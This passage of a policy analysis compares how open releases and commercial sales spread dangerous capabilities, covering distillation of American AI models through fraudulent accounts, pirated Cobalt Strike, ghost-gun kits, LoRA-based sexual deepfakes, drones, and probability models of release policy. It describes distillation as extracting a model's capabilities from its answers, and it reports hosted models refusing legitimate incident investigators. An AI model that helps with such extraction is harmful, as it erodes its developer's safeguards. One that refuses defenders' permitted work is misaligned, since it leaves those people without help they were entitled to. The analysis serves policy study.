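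American developers have spent heavily on protecting their models' weights from theft. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation gets round this protection because it needs only a model's answers. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has improved its own model this way, others can freely distil from that model.

If the developer then releases the new model's weights, the capability moves from the commercial route to open release. Criminal gangs and lone individuals are unlikely to manage to distill a frontier model themselves, because that takes a good model to start from, many chips and capable engineers. But if a large company does it and puts the result on a public website, they can download it.

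Filters that look for dangerous questions may not detect distillation. The campaigns Anthropic described in February 2026 mainly targeted coding, reasoning and the ability to use other software, which ordinary customers also ask for help with every day. Improving a model's coding this way may also make it better at hacking, even if none of the copied answers were about hacking.

### Anthropic's figures

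In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In its September report, it accused seven.

| Developer | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July |
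| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June–July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

Xiaomi and SenseTime were the other two in September. The later numbers are far higher, but they are a poor measure of how fast distillation grew, because they cover different periods and Anthropic may have got better at detecting it.

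Alibaba's campaign reached nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. A person typing questions would not send nearly that many, but an AI agent working on a large program might. This could be one reason a seller that can see every request still has trouble telling a distiller from a legitimate customer.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which is an interested party. It competes with the companies it accuses and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), has consistently supported export restrictions on China. "Illicit distillation" is Anthropic's own term. Distillation is not itself illegal, as NDTV reports, though using it to copy a leading model without permission breaks the American companies' terms of use. Anthropic said in February that it had traced the campaigns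 through internet addresses, request details and the servers involved, which is the sort of evidence only the provider and its partners have.

The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse five of the same developers, plus StepFun. This makes the basic accusation more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American companies. Their advisory also contains at least one mistake about dates. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 wasn't released until that August. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version, but the advisory doesn't say so.

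### How much distillation explains

There is much less agreement about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of the six companies' strategy. The Republican chairmen of two House committees made almost as strong a claim on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese models. Finding 3 of their report, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), is that "much of the PRC’s apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

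In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China cite federal investigations that found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which all use Chinese models. These companies could explain why they had chosen the models but were unlikely to know how Chinese developers had trained them. The committees also consulted American AI developers, who have a commercial interest in the committees' conclusions, and received classified briefings that outsiders can't assess. John Moolenaar, one of the chairmen, had already co-sponsored a bill to punish distillation with sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The Select Committee had concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek was "highly likely" to have used unlawful distillation.

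According to Finding 3, American firms also help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* identifies these firms as data-labelling companies, which pay people to write and grade examples. A Chinese developer can therefore buy some of the human judgement that goes into American models without querying those models.

The researcher Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on China in written testimony that the distillation campaigns are serious but do not fully explain Chinese progress. He argued that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. Reuters, whose investigation drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, likewise found the practice widespread but reported that it can't reproduce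 a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

When American officials raised the matter in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing definite, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

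Distillation became a well-known issue in 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. According to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, this was the first time a Chinese developer seemed to have innovated ahead of most American companies, but reports soon suggested that OpenAI had evidence the success was not entirely legitimate. The lag of a few months behind the American leaders is consistent with either explanation. A developer that copied each new American model would stay a few months behind, and so might one that did its own research and benefited from falling costs, as in the model by Pilz and colleagues.

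Test results are slightly more informative about whether a model was distilled. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distilled models may appear to match the originals on select benchmarks. CAISI's programming results for GLM-5.2 fit that description, but tuning the model to public tests could produce the same pattern without distillation.

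The counts of exchanges can't settle the question either, because they reflect how hard a developer tried to collect answers, not how much its model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that neither the agencies' nor Anthropic's disclosures quantify distillation's role in China's AI industry. The best evidence would come from comparing versions of the same model trained with and without the American models' answers, and only the Chinese developers have the data to do that.

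Hacking ability is a harder case for the view that distillation explains most of the progress. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but gave up because its defences were too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. The House committees' foreword cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model can build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. On Epoch AI's broader set of cyber tests, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. If Anthropic's claim and the developer's finding are both right, Z.ai got close to the frontier without copying Fable. It may have learned enough from weaker American models, including GPT-5.5, from which the security agencies say it took billions of tokens, or it may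 have done more of the work itself than its accusers say.

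## Four cases in which both routes carry the same capability

With hacking tools, home-made guns, sexual deepfakes and drones, people have downloaded all or part of each capability for free, and companies have also sold it. These cases allow a fairer comparison of the two routes than a published bomb design and a crate of centrifuge parts, which are too different from each other.

### Hacking tools

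Companies pay security testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Many testers use free programs such as Metasploit, a large collection of ready-made attacks, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from the memory of a Windows computer. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for the same kind of work, lets a tester control hacked computers from a central server and behave as a real intruder would. The American company Fortra has owned it since 2020 and sells it under licence. Criminals can use all three programs just as effectively as testers can.

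Security specialists disagree about whether anyone should publish free attack tools. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) outlines the dispute: critics say that publication lets attackers leave the development work to others, while supporters say that the tools teach new researchers and help defenders probe their own networks.

In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, mapped which hacking groups used free tools. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), he gathered data on 129 tools and looked for them in malware samples and published reports. The groups ranged from low-level malware gangs to skilled financial criminals and state hackers. As Litvak explained in an article for Intezer (2020), he compiled dozens of free code libraries in every way he could, recorded the resulting patterns, and searched for them in Intezer's database of malicious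 code. This let him find borrowed code inside larger programs, which earlier reports on the attackers had often missed.

Litvak theorised that criminals use these tools to reduce their costs, according to Malwarebytes' *VideoBytes* (2020). His map supports this only in part, because it records which groups used a tool but not how often, or what they would have done without it. A state group could probably have written its own version, but such groups do borrow. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russian military intelligence, spread partly through code based on Mimikatz.

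Cobalt Strike was just as popular with attackers, although only licensed customers were supposed to have it. In 2020, Recorded Future, another security company, found more than 10,000 command servers, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. Attackers use these servers to control the machines they have broken into. Unaltered copies of Cobalt Strike ran on 13.5% of them, or at least 1,350. Metasploit was among the most common open-source programs. The Cobalt Strike figure leaves out attackers who had changed its default settings but may include some legitimate testers.

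Fortra had not sold the program to these criminals. *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, in The Record, explains that they downloaded pirated copies, often of older versions, from illegal marketplaces. Once someone had removed the licence check, the program could spread almost like an open release. Cybersecurity Dive reports that criminals and state hackers used pirated copies to control computers inside a victim's network and keep their access. According to Microsoft, attackers used one against Ireland's public health service in 2021 and took over more than 80% of its IT system before demanding a ransom. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the types of ransomware associated with pirated copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

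#### The action against pirated copies

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share warnings about attacks, to disrupt the criminals' servers and internet domains. Police forces from several countries ran their own operation in June 2024. Europol, the EU's police agency, said internet companies had taken down 593 of the 690 addresses investigators reported to them.

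Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reports that the number of unauthorised copies the company saw in use fell by 80% in two years, and that the partners seized more than 200 malicious domains. It also says that attackers in the United States were by then keeping their access for less than a week. Fortra gives much of the credit to automated notices to hosting companies.

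These figures come from the company whose product was misused, and no outside count confirms them. Copies that attackers disguised well enough would not be counted. An 80% fall in pirated copies also does not mean 80% fewer attacks, because criminals can turn to free programs such as Sliver, which does a similar job. The fall is still large enough to suggest that the action made pirated copies harder to use.

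Fortra couldn't delete pirated copies of Cobalt Strike from criminals' computers, so it and its partners went after the servers used to control those copies. Without such a server, a copy is of little use to an attacker. Investigators can do the same to a criminal who uses Metasploit, but they first have to show that the server's owner is a criminal, because anyone may download and run Metasploit. Fortra knows who its Cobalt Strike customers are and can object to every other copy. The commercial product was therefore easier to disrupt, even after the seller had lost control of it.

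### Home-made firearms

People in the United States who may legally own a gun can generally also make one. Police call a home-made gun without a serial number a privately made firearm, and most other people call it a ghost gun. Investigators can't trace it to a shop or a buyer. Its maker can start from a 3D-printer design file or a kit with a nearly finished frame and the other parts.

In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published design files for a pistol that people could make almost entirely on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the company to take the files down, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies stayed online.

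Very few of those downloads led to a gun that police found at a crime scene. In 2020, seven years later, police in 20 large cities recovered 32 printed guns, according to figures from the gun control group Everytown (cited in WUFT, 2025). One reason is that an all-plastic gun will probably melt after a few shots, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge*. Later designs combine printed and metal parts and last longer, but people who make them still depend on companies for the metal parts and the printer.

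Kits had a much greater effect. The Trace (2024), a news organisation that covers gun violence, reports that buyers could finish many of them in under 30 minutes with no more skill than assembling furniture takes. Ghost guns rose from less than 1% of the crime guns recovered in California in 2016 to more than 18% in 2021. One company, Polymer80, made over 88% of the identifiable ghost guns that police recovered at crime scenes nationwide between 2017 and 2021. The Trace (2025) reports that police recovered more than 92,000 ghost guns nationwide from 2017 to 2023, and that the vast majority came from kits.

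The kits supplied an almost complete weapon to people a gun shop would have turned away. Federal law did not at first treat kits as firearms, so sellers didn't have to check a buyer's background. Good Morning America reports that the kits were especially popular with teenagers, who needed only a credit card. Gun traffickers also wanted the kits because nobody could trace the weapons.

#### Before and after the kit rule

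In August 2022 a new rule from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) took effect. It required companies that sell kits to get a licence, put serial numbers on the parts and run background checks. People could still buy a kit if they passed the check.

Police in many places then recovered fewer ghost guns. The California figures below come from the California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026). The others come from The Trace, Times of San Diego (2025) and Massachusetts' *2024 Crime Gun Report*.

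| Place | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (all crime guns without serial numbers) | 13,251 | 12,440 | 10,603 | 10,208 | 8,877 |
| New York City | – | 436 | 400 | – | – |
| Philadelphia | – | 575 | 526 | – | – |
| Baltimore | – | 516 | 347 | – | – |
| Washington, D.C. | – | 500 | 407 | – | – |
| San Diego County | – | 207 | 210 | 129 | – |
| Massachusetts | – | – | 304 | 205 | – |

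California has the longest series. Its count rose from 3,369 in 2019 to a peak in 2021, then fell by a third by 2025. It was still more than two and a half times the 2019 figure. The state's count of crime guns with serial numbers hardly changed, from 47,221 in 2021 to 46,288 in 2025, so a general decline in crime or policing can't explain the fall. California's count of guns without serial numbers includes guns whose owners had filed off the number and some made before 1968, when federal law began to require serial numbers. These were probably a small part of the total at the peak, because the state recorded only about 1,200 guns without numbers a year in the early 2010s.

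The federal rule doesn't account for the whole decline. It took effect in late 2022, when California's count was already falling, and the state had also passed its own laws and sued sellers. Polymer80 also faced lawsuits and had effectively shut down by 2024. San Diego County recovered slightly more ghost guns in 2023, the first full year of the rule, than in 2022.

National figures show no clear fall by 2023. Smoking Gun, a site critical of the gun industry, reports ATF data in which police recovered 54,722 ghost guns across 2022 and 2023, about half of them (27,490) in 2023. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2022) warned that part of the earlier rise might come from more police forces reporting such guns. More reporting could also hide a fall. ATF's count of privately made firearms also includes devices that turn an ordinary gun into a machine gun, although they can't fire anything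 by themselves.

Comparing kit guns with printed guns avoids some of these problems, because police in the same cities recover both. Everytown (2025) found that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024. In the 20 cities with five years of data on printed guns, recoveries of those guns rose from 32 in 2020 to 325 in 2024. Everytown campaigned and went to court against kit sellers, so it has an interest in the first result, but the data came from the cities. The number of printed guns is still small, and police may have become better at recognising them.

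The supply of kits was therefore easier to interrupt than the supply of files. A government could regulate the few companies that made most of the kits, and a large manufacturer could go out of business. AM 920 The Answer's *Gun safety advocates warn of a surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons* notes that printed guns have no comparable seller, because people don't make or buy them through the firearms industry. But the rule didn't take kits already sold out of circulation. David Pucino of Giffords Law Center, which supports gun control, told The Trace that he expected a slow decline rather than a sudden end.

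The control on kits can be reversed. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, decided in March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2, but ruled only on whether ATF had the authority to issue it. The following year the Justice Department planned to rewrite the rule, according to AmmoLand's *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026). In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that the rule was unconstitutional. The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026) reports that his order protects only Defense Distributed and members of a gun rights group, and covers only some of the company's products. If higher courts agree with him, companies may be able to sell kits without checks again in states that have no law of their own.

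### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake picture or video of a real person naked or having sex, usually made without that person's consent. Someone who wants one can download an image model and run it at home, or pay a website to make it.

The open route begins with general image models such as Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, and Flux, released in August 2024. Neither can reliably depict a private person whose face it hasn't learned, so users train a variant on photographs of that person. They usually do this by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. One layer of a model is a table of numbers, *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, giving *W* + *BA*. If *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, training sets *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead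 of *d* × *k*. For a layer of 3,000 by 3,000 and an *r* of 16, that is 96,000 numbers instead of nine million.

Because a variant is small, it takes few resources to train and is easy to share. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that some creators said they had used only 20 photographs, and that a tutorial promised a result in 15 minutes on a powerful home graphics card. People who download a finished variant only need to know how to install it and run it with the original model.

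Hawkins and colleagues found that by December 2024 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, had 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, and they added almost 2,400 in December alone. Uploads jumped in August, the month of Flux's release, and by December 44% of the new Flux variants of this type depicted a real person. One widely used open model may have had a large effect within months, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

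A small number of users uploaded most of these variants. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded a "Celebrity" variant, about half had uploaded only one, while one user had uploaded 975. Money was not much of a motive on the site itself, where tips for these variants totaled about $1,500. In a smaller sample of about 2,000 variants from Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. The targets included actors and musicians but also people who were barely public figures, such as someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

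These counts don't measure how many sexual images were made or how many people made them. One person can download many variants, and each variant can produce any number of images. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images. They judged each variant's purpose by its name, tags and description. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason not to advertise that use. The study also left out private groups, where people may share more explicit variants.

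#### Undressing apps and Grok

Commercial "undressing" apps need no installation. A customer uploads a photograph of a clothed person, pays, and gets back a fake nude. The operator runs the model on rented computers. That model may be a modified version of an open one, in which case the commercial route brings openly released software to people who couldn't run it themselves.

San Francisco's city attorney, who sued the operators of 16 such websites in August 2024, said that people had visited them more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. As with downloads, the number of visits does not show how many people used the sites or how many pictures they made. Like spyware vendors, the operators depend on other companies. In 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 undressing sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of them, while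 54 let customers log in with a Google account. The operators also need payment companies and advertising. In June 2025 Meta sued a company that had repeatedly advertised its undressing app on Facebook and Instagram.

A hosted tool that already has a huge audience can spread the same capability very quickly, as xAI's chatbot Grok did. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of other people to show them in bikinis or less, and it often posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Some of these images didn't show real people and some weren't fake nudes, so the figure isn't a count of victims.

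In January X first limited Grok's image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. Reporters could still get such pictures from Grok some weeks later. Even so, X could change the tool for every user at once. It could have done this in December but didn't, so a supplier's ability to interrupt misuse helps only if the supplier is willing to use it or someone forces it to.

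The open route also depended partly on companies. In May 2025 Civitai banned models that depict real people, saying payment companies required it. Hawkins and colleagues had already seen that the site could enforce a rule when it chose to. They found no variants made for realistic pictures of children, which Civitai strictly banned, and the site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse images. Such bans make variants harder to find only for people who don't already have them.

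### Drones

Drones differ from the other three cases because neither route is enough alone. A builder has to buy motors, batteries and a radio, and also needs flight software, which is available for free, to keep the aircraft steady and guide it.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian airfields with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took about a year and a half to prepare. Each drone flew out of a wooden cabin on the back of a lorry, and a remote pilot controlled it through Russia's mobile phone network. Footage from the attack showed ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that hobbyists began developing in the late 2000s. An autopilot is especially useful over a mobile connection because it can hold the drone steady when the video lags or cuts out.

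Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated about 20, perhaps ten of them beyond repair. Either way, cheap drones had damaged bombers that Russia can't easily replace. Hobbyists supplied the flight software and companies supplied the parts, but the SBU had to get the drones and their explosives across the border, hide them and train the pilots. An armed group with the same software and parts but without a comparable organisation could do much less.

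The Shahed-136 is a larger drone, designed in Iran, that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities and now builds itself. It flies to coordinates set before launch and explodes on impact. Ukrainian intelligence took 52 components from one that came down in 2022 and traced 40 of them to 13 American companies. The rest came from companies in Canada, Switzerland, Japan, Taiwan and China. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined several types of Iranian drone that year and found that companies based in the United States made more than four-fifths of the components it studied.

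Most of these components were ordinary electronics, such as processors, that distributors sell in huge numbers for other products. A maker's name on a chip doesn't show that the maker sold it to Iran, and some chips were probably on the open market for years before they went into a drone. Such studies show that a country under heavy sanctions could still get the parts, but not how hard a part was to replace. Russia has since launched tens of thousands of Shaheds and simpler decoys at Ukraine.

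ArduPilot's developers oppose its use in weapons, but they can't stop anyone from downloading or modifying the program. The supply of parts is easier to interrupt, because factories need a constant supply and each order passes through companies that can refuse it. However, parts have far more sellers than gun kits, and many more innocent buyers. Governments could regulate the handful of American companies that made most gun kits without affecting anyone else, but regulating the world's electronics distributors would affect those innocent buyers too.

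### The two routes compared

| | Open route | Commercial route | Does the difference hold in all four cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Files reach anyone within hours. Wide use took months for deepfake models and years for printed guns | Goods take longer to deliver. Use of gun kits grew over about five years, use of Grok within days | No |
| Number of users | Millions of downloads of deepfake models, but few printed guns at crime scenes. Unknown for attack tools and flight software | Far more kit guns than printed guns at crime scenes. Very large for undressing apps and Grok. Unclear for attack tools | No |
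| Skill required | Some in every case, to install, adapt or build | Almost none for undressing apps and Grok, little for gun kits, much more for Cobalt Strike and drone parts | No |
| Visibility | The publisher can't see who uses a copy | The seller sees the first buyer or user, but not people with pirated copies or resold parts | Yes, but only as far as the first sale |
| Reversibility | Nobody could recall the copies | Suppliers could stop new sales or change a hosted tool, but not recall kits, parts or pirated programs | Yes for new supply, no for what people already have |

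Free files always spread faster than goods, but they didn't always lead to people using the capability sooner. Far more people armed themselves with kits than with design files, because a kit left the buyer with half an hour's work. Undressing apps and Grok similarly removed most of the work from making a deepfake. A company earns more when its product is easier to use, so it has a reason to do the difficult parts for its customers. Volunteers sometimes do this too, for example by releasing finished model variants, which take much less skill to use than to train. Cobalt Strike is an exception among the commercial products because its makers designed it for professionals.

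Commercial suppliers were easier to interrupt in every case, though for different reasons. A few companies made most gun kits. X controlled the computers that ran Grok. Fortra could identify copies it had not licensed, and attackers still needed servers to use them. The difference is smallest for drone parts, because many companies sell them and buyers can go through intermediaries. The number of suppliers and whether users have to keep returning to them therefore matter more than whether anyone pays.

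The effect sizes aren't comparable across the cases. Police count guns only after finding them, Civitai counts downloads, Fortra counts the pirated copies it can see, and Ukraine counts the drones it launched. Companies leave records of customers and sales that free software doesn't, which could make the commercial route look larger than it is. The figures for guns come only from the United States, where gun laws and the gun market are unusual.

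All four cases also appear here because both routes were already well known, and each had attracted enough attention for somebody to collect data. Capabilities that spread by only one route, or that hardly spread at all, are missing, so the cases can't show how often one route outpaces the other. They do disprove two simple rules: that open release always reaches more people, and that a seller always keeps control of what it sells. They are a poor guide to nuclear or biological weapons, because none depends on a material as hard to make as enriched uranium or on laboratory skills that take years to learn.

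## What closing one route achieves

Governments and companies usually act against one route at a time. They seize a shipment, withhold a model's weights or close a reseller's accounts, and the buyer then tries another route. How long this delays the buyer depends on what other routes are available and on whether the blocked item was what limited the buyer's progress. Two simple rules from probability theory help estimate the delay. The numbers in the examples are illustrative.

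### Several routes to one capability

Suppose an actor can obtain a capability by several routes, any one of which is enough. Each route has a rate, written λ, which is one divided by the average number of years it takes. If the routes are independent and the rates stay constant, the rates add up, and the expected time until the first route succeeds is

*E*[*T*] = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Suppose a criminal group could get a hacking model through a reseller at a rate of 0.60 a year, or a comparable foreign model at a rate of 0.35. The rates add up to 0.95, so the group waits 1.05 years on average. If the provider shuts out every reseller, only the foreign route is left, and the average wait rises to 2.86 years. Closing the foreign route instead would raise it only to 1.67 years.

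Closing one route achieves much less when there are many others. With ten suppliers, each supplying at a rate of 0.1 per year, a buyer waits one year on average. If one supplier refuses, the average wait grows by about six weeks. Each supplier can truthfully say that its refusal would hardly matter, although the buyer would get nothing if all ten refused.

### Several components needed together

A weapon that needs both knowledge and material isn't finished until its maker has both, so the time it takes is the longer of the two. If both times are exponential, which is what a constant rate implies, and average *a* and *b* years, the expected time for both is

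*E*[max] = *a* + *b* − 1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

The subtracted term is the expected time until the knowledge or the material arrives, whichever comes first. Suppose the knowledge takes six months on average and the material takes four years.

| Situation | Knowledge, mean years | Material, mean years | Expected years for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 4 | 4.06 |
| Someone publishes the knowledge | 0 | 4 | 4.00 |
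| Controls double the time for material | 0.5 | 8 | 8.03 |
| Purely digital capability, unpublished | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Purely digital capability, published | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing the knowledge saves the weapon-maker about three weeks, while the controls on material add almost four years. These figures assume that the weapon-maker can look for knowledge and material at the same time. If it can't order the material until it has the design, the two times add up to 4.5 years and publication saves the full six months, which is still far less than the delay from the controls. For a purely digital capability, publication removes the whole delay.

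The two rules work together because each component can have several sources. A mean wait of four years for the material is a rate of 0.25 per year. With two equally good suppliers, closing one halves that rate and doubles the mean wait to eight years. With five, closing one raises the wait only to five years. If Kemp is right that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge by itself, export controls leave one source of enriched uranium open.

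### Who is delayed

Commey extends the first rule from one actor to several groups and asks which of them a developer delays by withholding an AI model. A group's rate combines all the ways it could get an adequate substitute for the model. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, 0.70 for defenders and close to zero for opportunists.

If the model would be equally useful to everyone, the amount an open release adds for a group after *t* years is the chance that the group would still have no substitute without the release, e^(−λ*t*). The table uses *t* = 1.

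| Group | Mean time to a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Share of the capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists | Very long | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

Withholding the model therefore delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, on average, whenever the adversaries find substitutes at a higher rate. At these rates, defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time. If the adversaries' rate is instead 0.2 and the defenders' is 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much for the adversaries as for the defenders. Release can also help adversaries more even when they find substitutes faster, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

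The break-in at Hugging Face shows how a restriction can hamper a defender. According to Commey, the company's investigators first asked hosted models to analyse the attack. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the investigators used GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. One incident can't show how often hosted models refuse defenders or how long a typical defender would need to find an alternative.

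Commey's argument is strongest for states that already have an equivalent model, because withholding another one doesn't reduce their capabilities. But a developer who considers only states would overlook opportunists, who gain the most from an open release.

### A head start for defenders

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later. These defenders get a real head start only if they put a protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With defenders deploying protections at a rate μ and a window of τ years, the probability of this is

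*P* = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. In Commey's baseline μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. A window of one year then works about 70% of the time, one of three months 42%, and one of two weeks 9%. On these figures, a delay as short as Z.ai's two weeks for GLM-5.3 would rarely be enough for defenders to prepare.

Lengthening the window doesn't help much if defenders are slow. When defenders need two years on average and adversaries need only three months, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless one would hardly do better. Because a set date can pass without anyone being better protected, Commey recommends tying release to milestones such as tested patches.

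### Four policies compared

Commey then compares four policies by totaling the benefits of access, then subtracting the harm from misuse and a one-time loss for irreversible effects. The calculation covers 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including how fast each group finds substitutes and the amount of opportunistic misuse.

| Policy | Where it tends to do best | Share of combinations in which it is best |
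|---|---|---|
| Controlled hosted access | Severe opportunistic misuse and slow adversaries | 18.3% |
| Defenders first, then open release | Fairly high misuse, but great value in wide defensive use | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | Moderate misuse | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Very little misuse | 6.8% |

Users can remove the safeguards on open weights, but Commey assumes that many opportunists won't bother, so the safeguards still deter some misuse. They also hinder legitimate work, so minimal restrictions are best when there is little misuse to deter.

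The shares are not probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of values that Commey allows for the inputs. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide. A reader could defend any of the four policies by choosing inputs that support it.

The results are more informative about which inputs matter. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share changes much less with the speed of adversaries, falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. Within these ranges, the case for keeping a model closed depends more on how much harm opportunists would do with a free download, which nobody has measured, than on how soon a foreign state finds a substitute.

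### Testing the assumptions

The calculations treat the routes as independent, but an actor that loses one route usually tries harder at the others. If the criminal group in the first example loses its resellers and responds by raising the rate of its other route from 0.35 to 0.50, the average wait is two years instead of 2.86. Links between routes can also help a defender. Libya got drawings, centrifuge parts and manufacturing equipment through the same people, so it lost several sources at once when the Khan network collapsed. If Chinese developers depend on distillation as heavily as their accusers say, shutting out resellers could also slow the next open release. Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out shocks that affect several groups at once, competition for scarce inputs and groups learning from one another.

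Real programmes learn from their failures, and falling costs raise everyone's rate over time. A constant rate leaves out both effects, so it treats a programme that has failed for ten years as no closer to success than one that began yesterday. Some routes also open at a fairly predictable time. Open models, for example, have recently matched the best closed ones on hacking after four to seven months. If a comparable open model is certain to appear in six months and the criminal group can run it, the group waits 0.40 years on average with its two original routes open, and 0.46 years if the provider has closed the faster one. Closing that route therefore delays the group by about three weeks, compared with nearly two years in the first example. Any estimate of what a restriction achieves should begin with the date when a free substitute is likely to appear.

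The last assumption is that an actor either has the capability or doesn't. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, which may be enough for some criminals but not others. Commey notes that one model can replace another for finding flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion. Moonshot also recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, so many people who can download the model can't run it. Commey adds such delays in an extension where everyone gets the weights on the same day but some need longer to put them to use. In that case, immediate release is better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders are ready sooner than sophisticated adversaries.

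### Whether defenders can use what they learn

Getting a capability early helps defenders only if they can use it to protect something. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publication tends to improve security in some fields and worsen it in others. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and many computers install it automatically. This describes browsers better than industrial equipment, where fixes take months.

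Publishing a dangerous capability doesn't always lead to an easy defense. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Publishing how to make a pathogen may not lead to a vaccine, as the long search for an HIV vaccine suggests. A published centrifuge design can help someone make a nuclear bomb without helping others build better shelters.

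Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a cloned voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Detection software may help, but developers can train a generator to evade it. In 2020, when the main worry was fake text, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. Models that find software flaws may be better for defenders than they expected, since these flaws can be fixed. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) likewise argues that the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

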